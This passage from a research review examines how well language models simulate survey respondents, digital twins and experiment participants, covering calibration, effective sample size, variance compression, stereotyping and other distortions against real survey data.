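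Even digital twins, which researchers build from detailed information about each person, can predict individual answers poorly. Wang and colleagues tested published twins of 2,058 Americans on 12 experiments, running the twins on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The median correlation within conditions between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.028. In an experiment on framing, the twins reproduced the effect fairly closely, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 among people, but they were useless for calibration because the correlation was only 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, the twins' effect had the wrong sign.

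The researchers then considered a study that recruited only 90 percent of its intended participants. Making up for the missing 10 percent requires a correlation of about 0.32, the square root of 0.1. The twins never made up for the missing participants in 500 repetitions of each of the 12 experiments at their actual sizes.

A test on how far Democrats and Republicans exaggerate each other's hostility was more favourable, because a person's party bears directly on the answer. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22, and no model reduced the variance by more than 6.9 percent. Later versions came closer to the human averages in all three model families, but in one family the correlation fell slightly. Better models may raise these figures, but part of the limit comes from people, who change their answers from one occasion to the next and whose view on one issue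 often does little to predict their view on another.

Larger gains are possible when the model has more information. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), every outcome comes from a real participant, and the analysis adjusts for the model's prediction as it would for any other background characteristic. The model can use information that ordinary statistical methods handle badly, such as text. In one setting, this improved precision about as much as enlarging the trial by nearly 50 percent.

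### How many people a model is worth

Effective sample size describes what a model adds to a particular study. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measure the model on its own. They ask it what percentage of a population would choose each option, and count it as worth w respondents if its squared error, averaged over many questions, equals that of an estimate from w randomly chosen people. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, one person's answer has a variance, summed over the two options, of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A model that predicts 70 to 30 has a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so on this question it does as well as 0.48/0.02 = 24 people.

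Across 961 questions from older surveys, sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. On 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026, after every model had been trained, they were worth 7 to 49. The figures are higher because the new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 345 respondents on questions from the US General Social Survey and 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes, which suggests that it had memorised some of the General Social Survey's published results.

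A pollster can pool such a model's prediction with answers from n real respondents by counting the prediction as w extra people. The pooled estimate is then as accurate, on average, as one from n + w respondents. With PPI, the gain instead grows in proportion to the human sample. For a model worth 23 people with a correlation of 0.3, pooling adds more than PPI in samples below about 230 people, and less in larger ones. Pooling also does not guarantee an unbiased estimate on each question. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and a pollster cannot tell in advance which questions these will be.

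Adding more models barely helps, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On the older surveys, the sixteen models together would have been worth 207 respondents if their errors had been unrelated, but even the most favourable combination was worth only 25. When the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time, so agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right.

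Because of the same overlap, real answers from the whole population can help correct a model's estimates for subgroups. Suppose a model predicts that 50 percent of all adults and 60 percent of young adults support a policy, and a poll finds that 45 percent of all adults do. If the model overestimates both groups by the same amount, adding its predicted gap of 10 points to the poll figure gives 55 percent for young adults and removes the error. Bang and colleagues found that this adjustment raised the worth of Claude Fable 5.2's subgroup estimates from 27 respondents to 116. Putting the overall poll result in the prompt raised it to 163.

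Real results from other questions in the same survey also helped, though asking people directly helped more. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people every question and pooling their answers with the model's was equivalent to surveying 81 respondents. Asking 100 people half the questions and using the model to infer the rest was equivalent to surveying 72.

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, use another measure, the equivalent sample size. This is the amount of task-specific data a conventional machine-learning model would need to predict as accurately as the language model. In a long-running US study of household income, it was large for some economic variables and much smaller for others. Because the equivalent sample size varies in this way, a figure from one kind of question should not be applied to another.

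### What calibration needs

Calibration requires human answers to the question under study, from the population the conclusion is about. If the 100 people in the donation example were all students, the corrected estimate would be for students. When researchers know how their sample differs from the target population, they can reweight it, but this works only if the weights capture the differences that matter. Wang and colleagues measured the models' errors in one sample of Americans and applied the correction to another. They could not say whether the corrected figures were accurate, because nobody had asked the second group the questions.

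The correction must also match the quantity being estimated. In the donation table, the average error is zero, so correcting the overall average would leave the party gap at $14. To correct the gap, the researcher has to measure the error separately for each party. Similarly, when Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to a fine-tuned model's dietary estimates, the error fell for six of the seven subgroups they examined but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women. Calibration changes only the estimate, so individual answers remain as inaccurate as before.

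Small human samples add uncertainty, and few studies check whether the resulting confidence intervals contain the true value as often as they should. The respondents must also be human, and Wang and colleagues warn that AI agents can now complete online surveys and pass common attention checks, which would contaminate the answers used to correct the model.

Hullman and colleagues question whether a researcher who has collected enough human answers to measure the model's bias reliably still needs the model. For many studies, a gain of a few percent will not justify the extra work, though it may when participants are expensive and the stakes are high, as in research on health interventions. Calibration cannot help with people whom researchers cannot question, such as those of past centuries, because measuring the model's error requires new human answers.

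## Simulated survey answers compared with real surveys

Calibration corrects a model's errors one question at a time. To learn where these errors usually occur, researchers write a persona prompt for each respondent to an existing survey and compare the simulated answers with the real ones. Because each simulated respondent is based on a real one, differences between the two sets of answers do not come from sampling different kinds of people.

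Researchers compare simulated and real surveys on the share choosing each option, the spread of answers, the differences between groups, and the correlations between questions. They usually report errors in the shares in percentage points. If 50, 30 and 20 percent of people choose three options and the simulated shares are 70, 20 and 10 percent, the errors are 20, 10 and 10 points, an average of about 13.

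### The first comparisons

Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for such comparisons, which they collectively called algorithmic fidelity. Readers should be unable to tell the model's text from text written by people, and should be able to infer from an answer what kind of person the prompt described. The answer's content and tone should follow naturally from the prompt. The relationships among traits, attitudes and behaviour should match those in human data.

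GPT-3 did well on these criteria. Raters who read short lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans thought a person had written about 62 percent of the human lists and about 61 percent of GPT-3's. The correlation between predicted and reported votes was 0.90 for the 2012 presidential election, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020, although the training data ended before the 2020 election. The predicted vote shares were less exact. GPT-3 predicted that 47 percent of respondents had voted for Donald Trump in 2020, but 41 percent had. Presidential votes were also unusually easy to predict because the prompts stated each person's party and ideology. Predictions were much weaker for people who leaned towards neither party.

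*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine models with those of 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. When the prompt described nobody in particular, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Models trained only to continue text came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models trained further on human ratings came closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people, and one of them gave President Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. Telling a model which group to answer for reduced the mismatch but did not remove it. People over 65 were among the groups the models represented worst.

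In 2024 Bisbee and colleagues tested whether simulated answers would support the analyses that political scientists run. They had ChatGPT answer as respondents to the American National Election Study, the survey Argyle and colleagues had used, and rate its feelings towards various social groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated ratings varied less. They then used regression to relate the ratings to traits such as age and party. In 48 percent of cases the coefficient differed significantly from the one in the human data. In about a third of those cases it had the opposite sign, so a trait that went with cooler feelings among real respondents could go with warmer ones in the simulated data.

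Bisbee and colleagues also repeated the same prompt over three months and got significantly different results. Companies update the models they host, so a simulated survey may be impossible to reproduce even when its author publishes every prompt. The results of a human survey may also change over three months, but that change is information about the public. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) adds that simulated data involve neither a sampling process nor a real response process, which survey statistics are meant to describe.

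### Tests by polling organisations

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, published its own test in September 2026, using digital twins of people on its survey panel. According to Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) in *Necessary for What?*, Pew gave a language model each panelist's demographic profile and earlier answers, then asked it to complete new questionnaires as that person. The model therefore had more information about each person than the short descriptions in the early studies provided.

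The AI twins still did a poor job of estimating public opinion, as Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*. Errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The second distortion is serious in a poll, because the size of the minority is often what makes a result newsworthy. A few months earlier, Pew Research Center had described similar problems in a summary of existing studies, some of them its own. AI estimates stereotyped groups, represented Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understated how much people disagree. Pew uses its experiments to learn about the method and does not report their output as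 public opinion.

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of its own human panel, has run a longer series of tests. It has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated respondents, but its results agree with Pew's and with academic work. Morris's *Synthetic Sampling Report*, which covers the first test, found average errors of 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. For demographic subgroups, the average error was 8 points. Errors were larger on questions that went beyond the models' training data. As in the donation example, errors in different groups can cancel out, so a client who checks only the overall figure cannot tell whether the figures for women and men are right.

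Better models and longer prompts did not reliably make simulated answers more accurate. For *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Verasight switched to GPT-5, let the model reason before answering, and added to the prompt whether each person voted and one of their attitudes. Accuracy sometimes fell, and on immigration the simulated answers were off by 11.3 points.

These tests mostly concerned politics, so Verasight then tested whether models do better on other subjects. In January 2026, Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* compared simulated and human answers on a range of topics, including how often people take a break from digital devices for their wellbeing. The model failed to reproduce human response patterns on both political and non-political questions. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* also separates questions that allow one answer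 from questions that allow several. On the second type, the model systematically left out some options that people did select. A company using such data to find out why customers leave could miss one of the reasons.

How closely simulated answers match real surveys depends more on how familiar the question is than on its subject. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report four experiments that copied methods popular in the industry. One system, THESEUS, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections, two questions that pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. The system was therefore most accurate on questions for which recent polls were already available for free. Verasight's *Did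 Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* also found larger errors in synthetic data than in polling averages.

### Variance compression and exaggerated groups

Simulated answers can vary too little overall yet differ too much between groups. In the invented example below, four supporters from each of two parties rate a policy from 0 to 10.

| | Real people | Simulated respondents |
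|---|---|---|
| Party A | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Party B | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 7, 7, 8, 8 |
| Gap between party averages | 2 | 3 |
| Variance within each party | 5 | 0.25 |
| Variance between parties | 1 | 2.25 |
| Total variance | 6 | 2.5 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 17% | 90% |

The total variance is the variance within the parties plus the variance between them. Among the real people, party explains 1/6 of the total, or about 17 percent. The simulated ratings vary less overall, but party explains 2.25/2.5 of their variance, or 90 percent. Even if the model had kept the gap between the party averages at 2, party would have explained 80 percent, because simulated supporters of the same party give such similar ratings.

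*LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026) summarises a working paper in which Dalloul and Pfeifer compared five language models with surveys that ask what inflation will be. The models came within a percentage point of the average human expectation, but their answers were much less spread out. In the human surveys, between 44 and 70 percent of respondents gave an answer more than three points away from the most common one. Almost no simulated respondent did. Economists want to know about people with extreme expectations because they may save, borrow or bargain over wages differently.

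Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured how much group membership explains the variation in real and simulated survey answers. They gave two Claude models and two Llama models ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, using data from 63 countries for the latter. When asked for the percentage choosing each option, most of the models matched the overall distribution of answers well. But group identity explained far more of the variation in the simulated answers than in the real ones. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent in the simulated attitudes. For confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation among people and up to 67 percent in a model.

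Some of the smaller excesses may be due to chance, though chance cannot explain a jump from 1.5 to 67 percent. Chen and colleagues used about 100 simulated profiles per question, and in a sample of that size, seven groups with no real differences would still appear to explain about 6 percent of the variation (6/99). The median excess on the American questions was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt.

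Chen and colleagues considered how the distortion would affect a team that used simulated respondents to choose which segment of the public to target. The models widened the gaps between segments by a factor of two to four. In at least half of the cases they misidentified the segment most in favour, and on the cross-cultural questions up to 41 percent of cases showed a large split where real people hardly differed.

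### Differences that disappear

Wang, Shan and Ku found the reverse problem, with models understating the differences between groups. They used 63 questions on economic inequality answered by 1,000 members of Pew's panel, and 27 questions on national identity answered by 1,513 Americans in the International Social Survey Programme. Each model was given a person's profile, with 15 demographic details, and eight of their other answers. In the median model, differences between groups were about a fifth as large as among the real respondents. For example, Black respondents on the panel were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a government priority, but seven of the eleven main models put the two groups within five points of each other. A conventional statistical model, fitted to other respondents' answers to the same question, gave a gap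 of 17 points, so the profiles and other answers contained enough information to predict most of the gap.

This result contradicts the evidence of exaggeration less than it seems to, because Wang, Shan and Ku studied only pairs of groups that differ by at least five points. That excluded the questions on which people hardly differ, where Chen and colleagues' models produced false splits. The same model could show false differences on some questions and miss real ones on others. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found both errors when it tested three leading models on ten surveys from the United States and Canada. Depending on the topic, the models compressed or exaggerated differences between groups, and they rarely matched the real surveys on which groups differ most. Two models could also misrepresent the same group in opposite directions.

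Ratto found that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than a demanding baseline, which gave every group the survey's average answer. This can happen even when a model correctly ranks the groups from less to more favourable. If 50 percent of one group and 60 percent of another support a policy, assigning both the average of 55 gives an error of 5 points for each. A model that estimates 40 and 70 ranks the groups correctly but is off by 10 points for each.

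The type of question explains part of the pattern. Wang, Shan and Ku separated questions about people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, from questions about their attitudes, such as what the government should do. The median model reproduced 76 percent of the group differences in circumstances but only 22 percent of those in attitudes. Models also reversed some differences. In the real survey, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models made atheists the more likely group. Newer commercial models did better, but the best models of any kind still reproduced only about 60 percent of the differences in the Pew data, compared with about 80 percent for the statistical model.

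Savings may be easy to simulate because they are closely tied to income, which the profile states. Other facts about people's lives are harder to infer from a profile. Ratto found that models erased group differences in reported access to services and other lived experiences, but enlarged some differences by education, sex and race.

Wang, Shan and Ku also tested whether the group differences a model reproduces come from a person's earlier answers or from the demographic labels in the prompt. They paired each person's earlier answers with a randomly chosen stranger's profile. Among real respondents, those with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to hold stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside retirement accounts than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the simulated answers, the gap was 51 points when grouped by the income shown in the prompt, but only 2 points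 when grouped by the respondents' actual incomes. The simulated answers reflected the labeled income and almost nothing about income from the earlier answers. Researchers often validate simulated respondents by checking that they reproduce well-known group differences, but a model can pass much of that check using labels alone.

### How groups are portrayed

A model's written answers can misrepresent a group in ways that percentages do not capture. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson studied this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), using four models, 16 demographic identities and 3,200 human participants. They compared the models' answers with those of group members speaking for themselves and those of outsiders imagining what a member would say.

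The first problem is misportrayal. For a number of identities, the models' text was closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to what members wrote. A plausible reason is that web text seldom states its author's race, sex or disability, so passages that name a group are often written by outsiders, and a prompt that names the identity tends to produce similar text. Consistent with this explanation, replacing the identity label with a name common in the group made the answers more like members' own for some groups.

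The second problem they describe is flattening, in which a model's answers for one group vary less than the members' own answers. Wang, Shan and Ku use the same word for shrinking differences between groups, and the two need separate checks. A simulated survey could show a realistic gap between men and women while making all the women sound alike. Raising the model's temperature setting did not restore the missing variety. It makes the choice of each word more random but does not supply the range of experience that members of a group draw on.

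Simulated answers can also be more consistent with one another than real people's answers are. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports this over-coherence, along with a restricted range of answers and demographic effects that the human data do not support. Real respondents hold conflicting views, misread questions and change their minds halfway through. A researcher who uses simulated answers to decide whether ten questions measure one trait will therefore tend to overrate the questionnaire.

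### A favourable case from market research

The most encouraging comparison comes from consumer goods. In 2025, Maier and colleagues at the consultancy PyMC Labs and at Colgate-Palmolive published *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. The paper uses 57 surveys in which 9,300 people rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. Both firms would gain from a cheap substitute for consumer panels, so their commercial interest is the opposite of Verasight's.

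When the researchers asked a model directly for a number, its ratings fell in an unrealistically narrow range. So they had it reply in its own words, as a consumer of a stated age and income might, and converted the reply into a rating. They used an embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. With it, they compared the reply with five reference statements, ranging from a firm refusal to buy to a firm intention to buy. The closer the reply was to a statement, the more probability they assigned to that point on the scale.

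Suppose a reply's similarities to the five statements are 0.30, 0.32, 0.38, 0.46 and 0.40. Subtracting the lowest leaves 0, 0.02, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.10, which add up to 0.36. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of about 0, 6, 22, 44 and 28 percent, for an average rating of 3.9. This method spreads a hesitant reply over several points on the scale, whereas a forced choice would reduce it to a single number.

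With this method, the simulated ratings had a realistic spread, and the correlation between the products' average simulated and human ratings was about 90 percent of the attainable maximum. The researchers estimated that maximum by repeatedly splitting the human respondents into two halves and correlating the products' averages in one half with those in the other. Because the figure compares product averages, it is not evidence that a simulated shopper matches a particular person, and an error that is the same for every product would not lower it. The models ranked the products well only when given the consumers' traits.

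This success is compatible with the failures in opinion polling because the task is narrower. The product description given to the model contains much of what makes one product more appealing than another, and the company needs only a ranking within a familiar category. A poll question about a new law gives the model less relevant information, and the poll's users want the exact level of support in each group.

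Survey respondents can also say they would "probably" buy a product without having to pay for it, find it on a shelf or give up their usual brand. If people overstate their interest in new products, an ideal stand-in for them will overstate it equally. To test whether the method forecasts sales, the company would have to compare the simulated ratings with what customers later bought.

### Why the errors arise

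One proposed cause is that models give the most likely answer too often, which can exaggerate some differences between groups and erase others. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another would say yes. If it gives each simulated respondent the likelier answer, everyone in the first group says yes and everyone in the second says no, so a gap of 20 points becomes 100. If the true shares are instead 60 and 55 percent, everyone in both groups says yes and the gap disappears.

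Chen and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. Asking for percentages instead of single answers brought the overall distribution much closer to the human one. On the American questions, the distance between the two distributions fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). But the models still exaggerated the importance of identity when they gave percentages, so some of the stereotyping must be in the probabilities themselves.

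A second explanation is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The clearest evidence is Santurkar and colleagues' comparison, in which models with and without this training resembled different parts of the public. The assistant model that gave the same answer 200 times is further evidence. According to Ricottone's notes (2026), AAPOR's *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026) says that simulated answers are too uniform because developers tune models to avoid controversial positions, and that the problem is worst for marginalised groups, culturally specific ideas and emotional topics. But avoiding controversy cannot fully explain the uniformity, because the models' inflation forecasts were just as uniform and few people would take offence at a forecast of 8 percent.

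A third possible explanation is that the training data includes too little text from some groups. Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities, many of whom have had less opportunity to publish their views. A shortage of text is a less obvious explanation for the errors Pew found on Republicans, who are numerous and write a great deal. The raters and instructions used in further training are a more likely source of those errors, although Pew's comparison does not separate the two explanations.

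Larger models do not necessarily fix these problems. Chen and colleagues found that the more capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one. More human data from poorly covered groups would address the third cause directly, but *Plausible but Not Valid* warns that this data could become contaminated. If people publish simulated answers as survey data and developers train new models on them, the errors will enter the data researchers use to check later simulations.

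## Simulating particular individuals

Researchers judge a digital twin by comparing its answers with those of the person it represents. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Joon Sung Park, who led the best-known study of such twins, likens the model to a good friend or therapist who can guess what someone would say.

### From an interview to a twin

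For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. An AI interviewer asked questions from the American Voices Project, an existing study of Americans' lives, and added its own follow-ups. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

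Building a twin from this material requires no model training. The researchers put the whole transcript in a prompt, told the model to answer as that person would, and included at most four survey questions with their answer options. Other twins received the person's remaining survey answers, either in place of the transcript or along with it. A comparison group received only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. The researchers first used GPT-4o, and in 2026 they repeated the work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

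The test is fair only if the prompt does not contain the answer. The researchers therefore left the person's answers to the test questions out of the prompt, and excluded 27 General Social Survey questions that closely matched interview questions. On the remaining 150, a twin was correct if it chose the same option as the person it simulated.

### What a share of consistency means

| Source of the answers | Correct | Share of people's own consistency | The same share with GPT-4o |
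|---|---|---|---|
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 86% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 88% | 83% |
| Survey | 69.3% | 88% | 82% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 77% | 71% |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 75% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The average participant repeated 79.5 percent of their answers, or about 119 out of 150. The best twins matched 109, which is 92 percent of 119, but they were still wrong on 41 questions. With GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 86 percent, although only 68 percent of the answers were correct.

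Much of this score requires no knowledge of the individual. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer gets 89 questions right, which is 75 percent of people's own consistency. Demographic details raise this to 91, and the interview and survey together add about 18 more. The twins therefore closed 65 percent of the gap between demographic prediction and people's own consistency: (72.8 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4) = 0.65. The interview alone closed 47 percent.

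Some of the gain came from looking up answers in the interview. When Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check the transcripts of 200 participants, it found that the interview stated the answer to about 10 percent of the questions and implied the answer to another 31 percent. For example, someone who has been on disability benefits for 17 years probably has no supervisor at work. On the remaining questions, the interview twins still did 5 points better than the demographic ones. A much shorter interview might be enough, because deleting a random 80 percent of the transcript lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points.

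Training on other participants' answers to the same questions helped further. An open model fine-tuned this way on interviews and surveys reached 75.2 percent, while one fine-tuned on demographic details reached 62.2 percent. But conventional decision trees, trained on survey answers and demographic details, reached 72.6 percent, about the same as the best untrained twins. Unlike the trees, those twins can answer a question nobody else has answered yet. After collecting the data and doing the first analyses, several of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

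### Questions on new subjects

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built twins from a long questionnaire and published the data. In four sessions totalling about two and a half hours, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. Of these questions, 88 came from well-known experiments on judgement and a study of prices. The researchers withheld these 88 from the twins and asked participants them again in the last session.

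Near misses on numerical questions earned partial credit, calculated as 1 minus the error as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. By this measure, the twins were 71.7 percent accurate and people were 81.7 percent consistent with their own answers, so the twins reached 88 percent of people's consistency. Random answers scored 59.2 percent, or 72 percent of people's consistency, because a random rating is often near the right one.

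The same team and other colleagues then tested the twins on new material in 19 studies with 1,784 of the original participants (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*). The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. For each outcome, the researchers correlated people's answers with their twins' answers across participants.

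| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full questionnaire | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given hundreds of additional answers were no more accurate than twins given only demographic details, since the difference of 0.002 could easily be due to chance. The additional answers improved the correlation, but only to 0.197. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation that low means the twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Changing the model or its settings raised the correlation to 0.232 at best.

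Part of the problem was that the questionnaire contained little information about how people would respond to the new studies. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional model on the same questionnaire data and up to 650 people's actual answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as this model did with about 180 people's answers, so they were making reasonable use of the questionnaire.

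*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found a similar limit in Taiwan. Three open models received each respondent's answers to 28 questions from a study of the 2024 election and predicted that person's answers to other questions. Without any examples from other respondents, the best model predicted 52 percent of answers exactly, compared with 47 percent for always giving the most common answer and about 25 percent for guessing. A random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, reached 58 percent after training on other Taiwanese respondents' answers.

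Accuracy was highest, at 67 percent, for attitudes tied to a political party, because party loyalty links many of a person's opinions. It was lowest, at 23 percent on average, for a question with an 11-point scale running from independence to unification with China. The random forest reached 56 percent on that question, possibly because it had learned which points on the scale Taiwanese people usually choose. Removing the models' safety training hardly changed one model's accuracy and made the other two 2 and 6 percentage points less accurate.

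### Why accuracy can hide individual differences

A twin can be accurate on average simply by staying close to the typical answer. Suppose people's answers have variance V, and the twins' answers have the same average and variance. If the correlation between the two is r, the twins' average squared error is:

V + V − 2rV = 2V(1 − r)

Predicting the average answer for everyone gives a mean squared error of V, the variance of people's answers. Digital twins whose answers are as varied as people's have an error of 2V(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the twins' answers and people's, so they beat the average only if r is above 0.5. At r = 0.2, their error is 1.6V. Moving every twin's answer towards the average can reduce this to V(1 − r²) = 0.96V at best, only 4 percent below the error of the average answer, and makes the twins' answers less varied than people's.

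Correlation can also improve while accuracy barely changes. Stand-ins A and B in the earlier table were both off by two points on average, but only B ranked people correctly. In Peng and colleagues' study, the full questionnaire raised the twins' correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 on participants' ratings of how much they felt a lack of control, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

The correlation between simulated and real scores can depend on whether it is calculated within each person or across people. Park and colleagues' main correlations for personality and the games compare several scores within one person. Toubia and colleagues' participants averaged 4.0 for agreeableness and 2.7 for neuroticism on a scale from 1 to 5. A twin that gave everyone this typical profile would match the pattern of most people's scores without using any information about them. Comparing people with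 one another on the same trait or game removes this advantage.

| | Correlation within a person | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Personality, interview twins | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Personality, same people two weeks later | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Games, interview twins | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Games, same people two weeks later | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The interview twins captured a good deal about how people's personalities differ, but almost nothing about who would be more generous or trusting with money. In the games, none of the untrained twins was clearly more accurate than simply predicting the average choice for every person.

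### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identified five ways their twins misrepresented people. Park and colleagues looked for the same problems in twins they built with Claude Opus 5.5 and found that some were much smaller.

Peng and colleagues call the first distortion insufficient individuation, meaning that twins stay too close to the model's default answers. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed by 0.175 from the answers of a model given no information about the person, and by 0.252 from the person's own. In Park and colleagues' study, twins built from interviews and surveys agreed with their person 73 percent of the time and with a model without that information 64 percent of the time, but their answers still varied less than people's. Predictions from limited information normally compress variance to some extent,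 and in Taiwan the random forest compressed answers more than two of the three language models did.

The second problem was stereotyping. The full twins were only 0.132 away from twins built from demographic details alone, about half their distance from real people. Park and colleagues' best twins matched the person slightly more often than they matched a demographic prediction.

The third, representation bias, is lower accuracy for some groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. In Park and colleagues' data, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 points with demographic details to 2.7 with interviews and surveys. People's own consistency also differed by 3.5 points between education groups, so unequal accuracy does not always mean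 the model is biased.

Ideological bias shifts the twins' answers in a consistent direction. Compared with the people they simulated, Peng and colleagues' twins expressed more trust in others, were more accepting of hiring algorithms and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. In Toubia and colleagues' earlier test, about 45 percent of people supported more deportations, while 74 percent of twins opposed them. Park and colleagues found almost no left–right bias, but their test did not cover attitudes to technology.

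The last distortion is hyper-rationality, meaning that twins' answers are better informed and better reasoned than people's. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 percent of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. About 45 percent of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5 percent risk of death but protected against a flu with a 10 percent risk, while only 4 percent of twins did. Twins did reproduce some human biases from famous experiments, probably because those experiments appeared in their training data. For example, they favoured a preselected option in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Adding more information about the person did not reduce hyper-rationality, and Park and colleagues' twins remained too rational in the games.

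Park and colleagues got better results partly because they used a newer model, which made every type of twin about 4 points more accurate on the General Social Survey than GPT-4o did. The choice of questions probably matters too. Park and colleagues' interviews covered politics, religion, family and work, which are also the subjects of the General Social Survey, while Peng and colleagues asked about topics that their own questionnaire hardly touched.

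### Treating a twin as its person

Some proposed uses of twins depend on getting individual answers right. Peng and colleagues mention twins that would negotiate, work or date on someone's behalf. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested twins that filled in surveys for paid online workers. A twin answered when the model gave its choice a probability above 75 percent, which happened on about half the questions, and left the rest to the worker. The twins' answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. The study describes this as highly accurate, but if workers' answers were evenly divided between 4, 5 and 6, always answering 5 would be off by only 0.67 points. The twins' error therefore has to be compared with that of a simple guess before it can count as evidence that a twin can predict its particular worker's answers.

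*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every twin as a "lossy representation" whose behaviour could have come from a similar person. Such a twin may be good enough for a company that wants to know how a type of customer would react, although the errors of individual twins do not always cancel out when their answers are averaged. Peng and colleagues' twins missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error expected from a sample of ten people. Pew's twins also gave poor estimates of public opinion, and the published Twin-2K-500 twins added almost nothing when researchers combined their answers with human ones.

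In decisions about one person, such as whom to hire or what to offer a customer, a twin can answer as a similar person would and still be wrong about what matters for the decision. Checking whether the twin repeats its answers does not reveal such errors. When Park and colleagues ran their best twins twice, the twins repeated 95 percent of their General Social Survey answers, while the people they represented repeated 80 percent.

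## Human experiments repeated with simulated participants

Simulated participants can reproduce the result of an experiment even if every one of them misrepresents the individual it stands in for, because most experiments measure a difference between two averages. To repeat an experiment with a language model, researchers write a persona prompt for each simulated participant and add either the treatment text or the control text from the human study. The model generates answers to the original questions, and the researchers compare the simulated treatment effect with the human one. Unlike with a person, researchers can test the same persona under both conditions without the first answer influencing the second, because they can start a new session for each.

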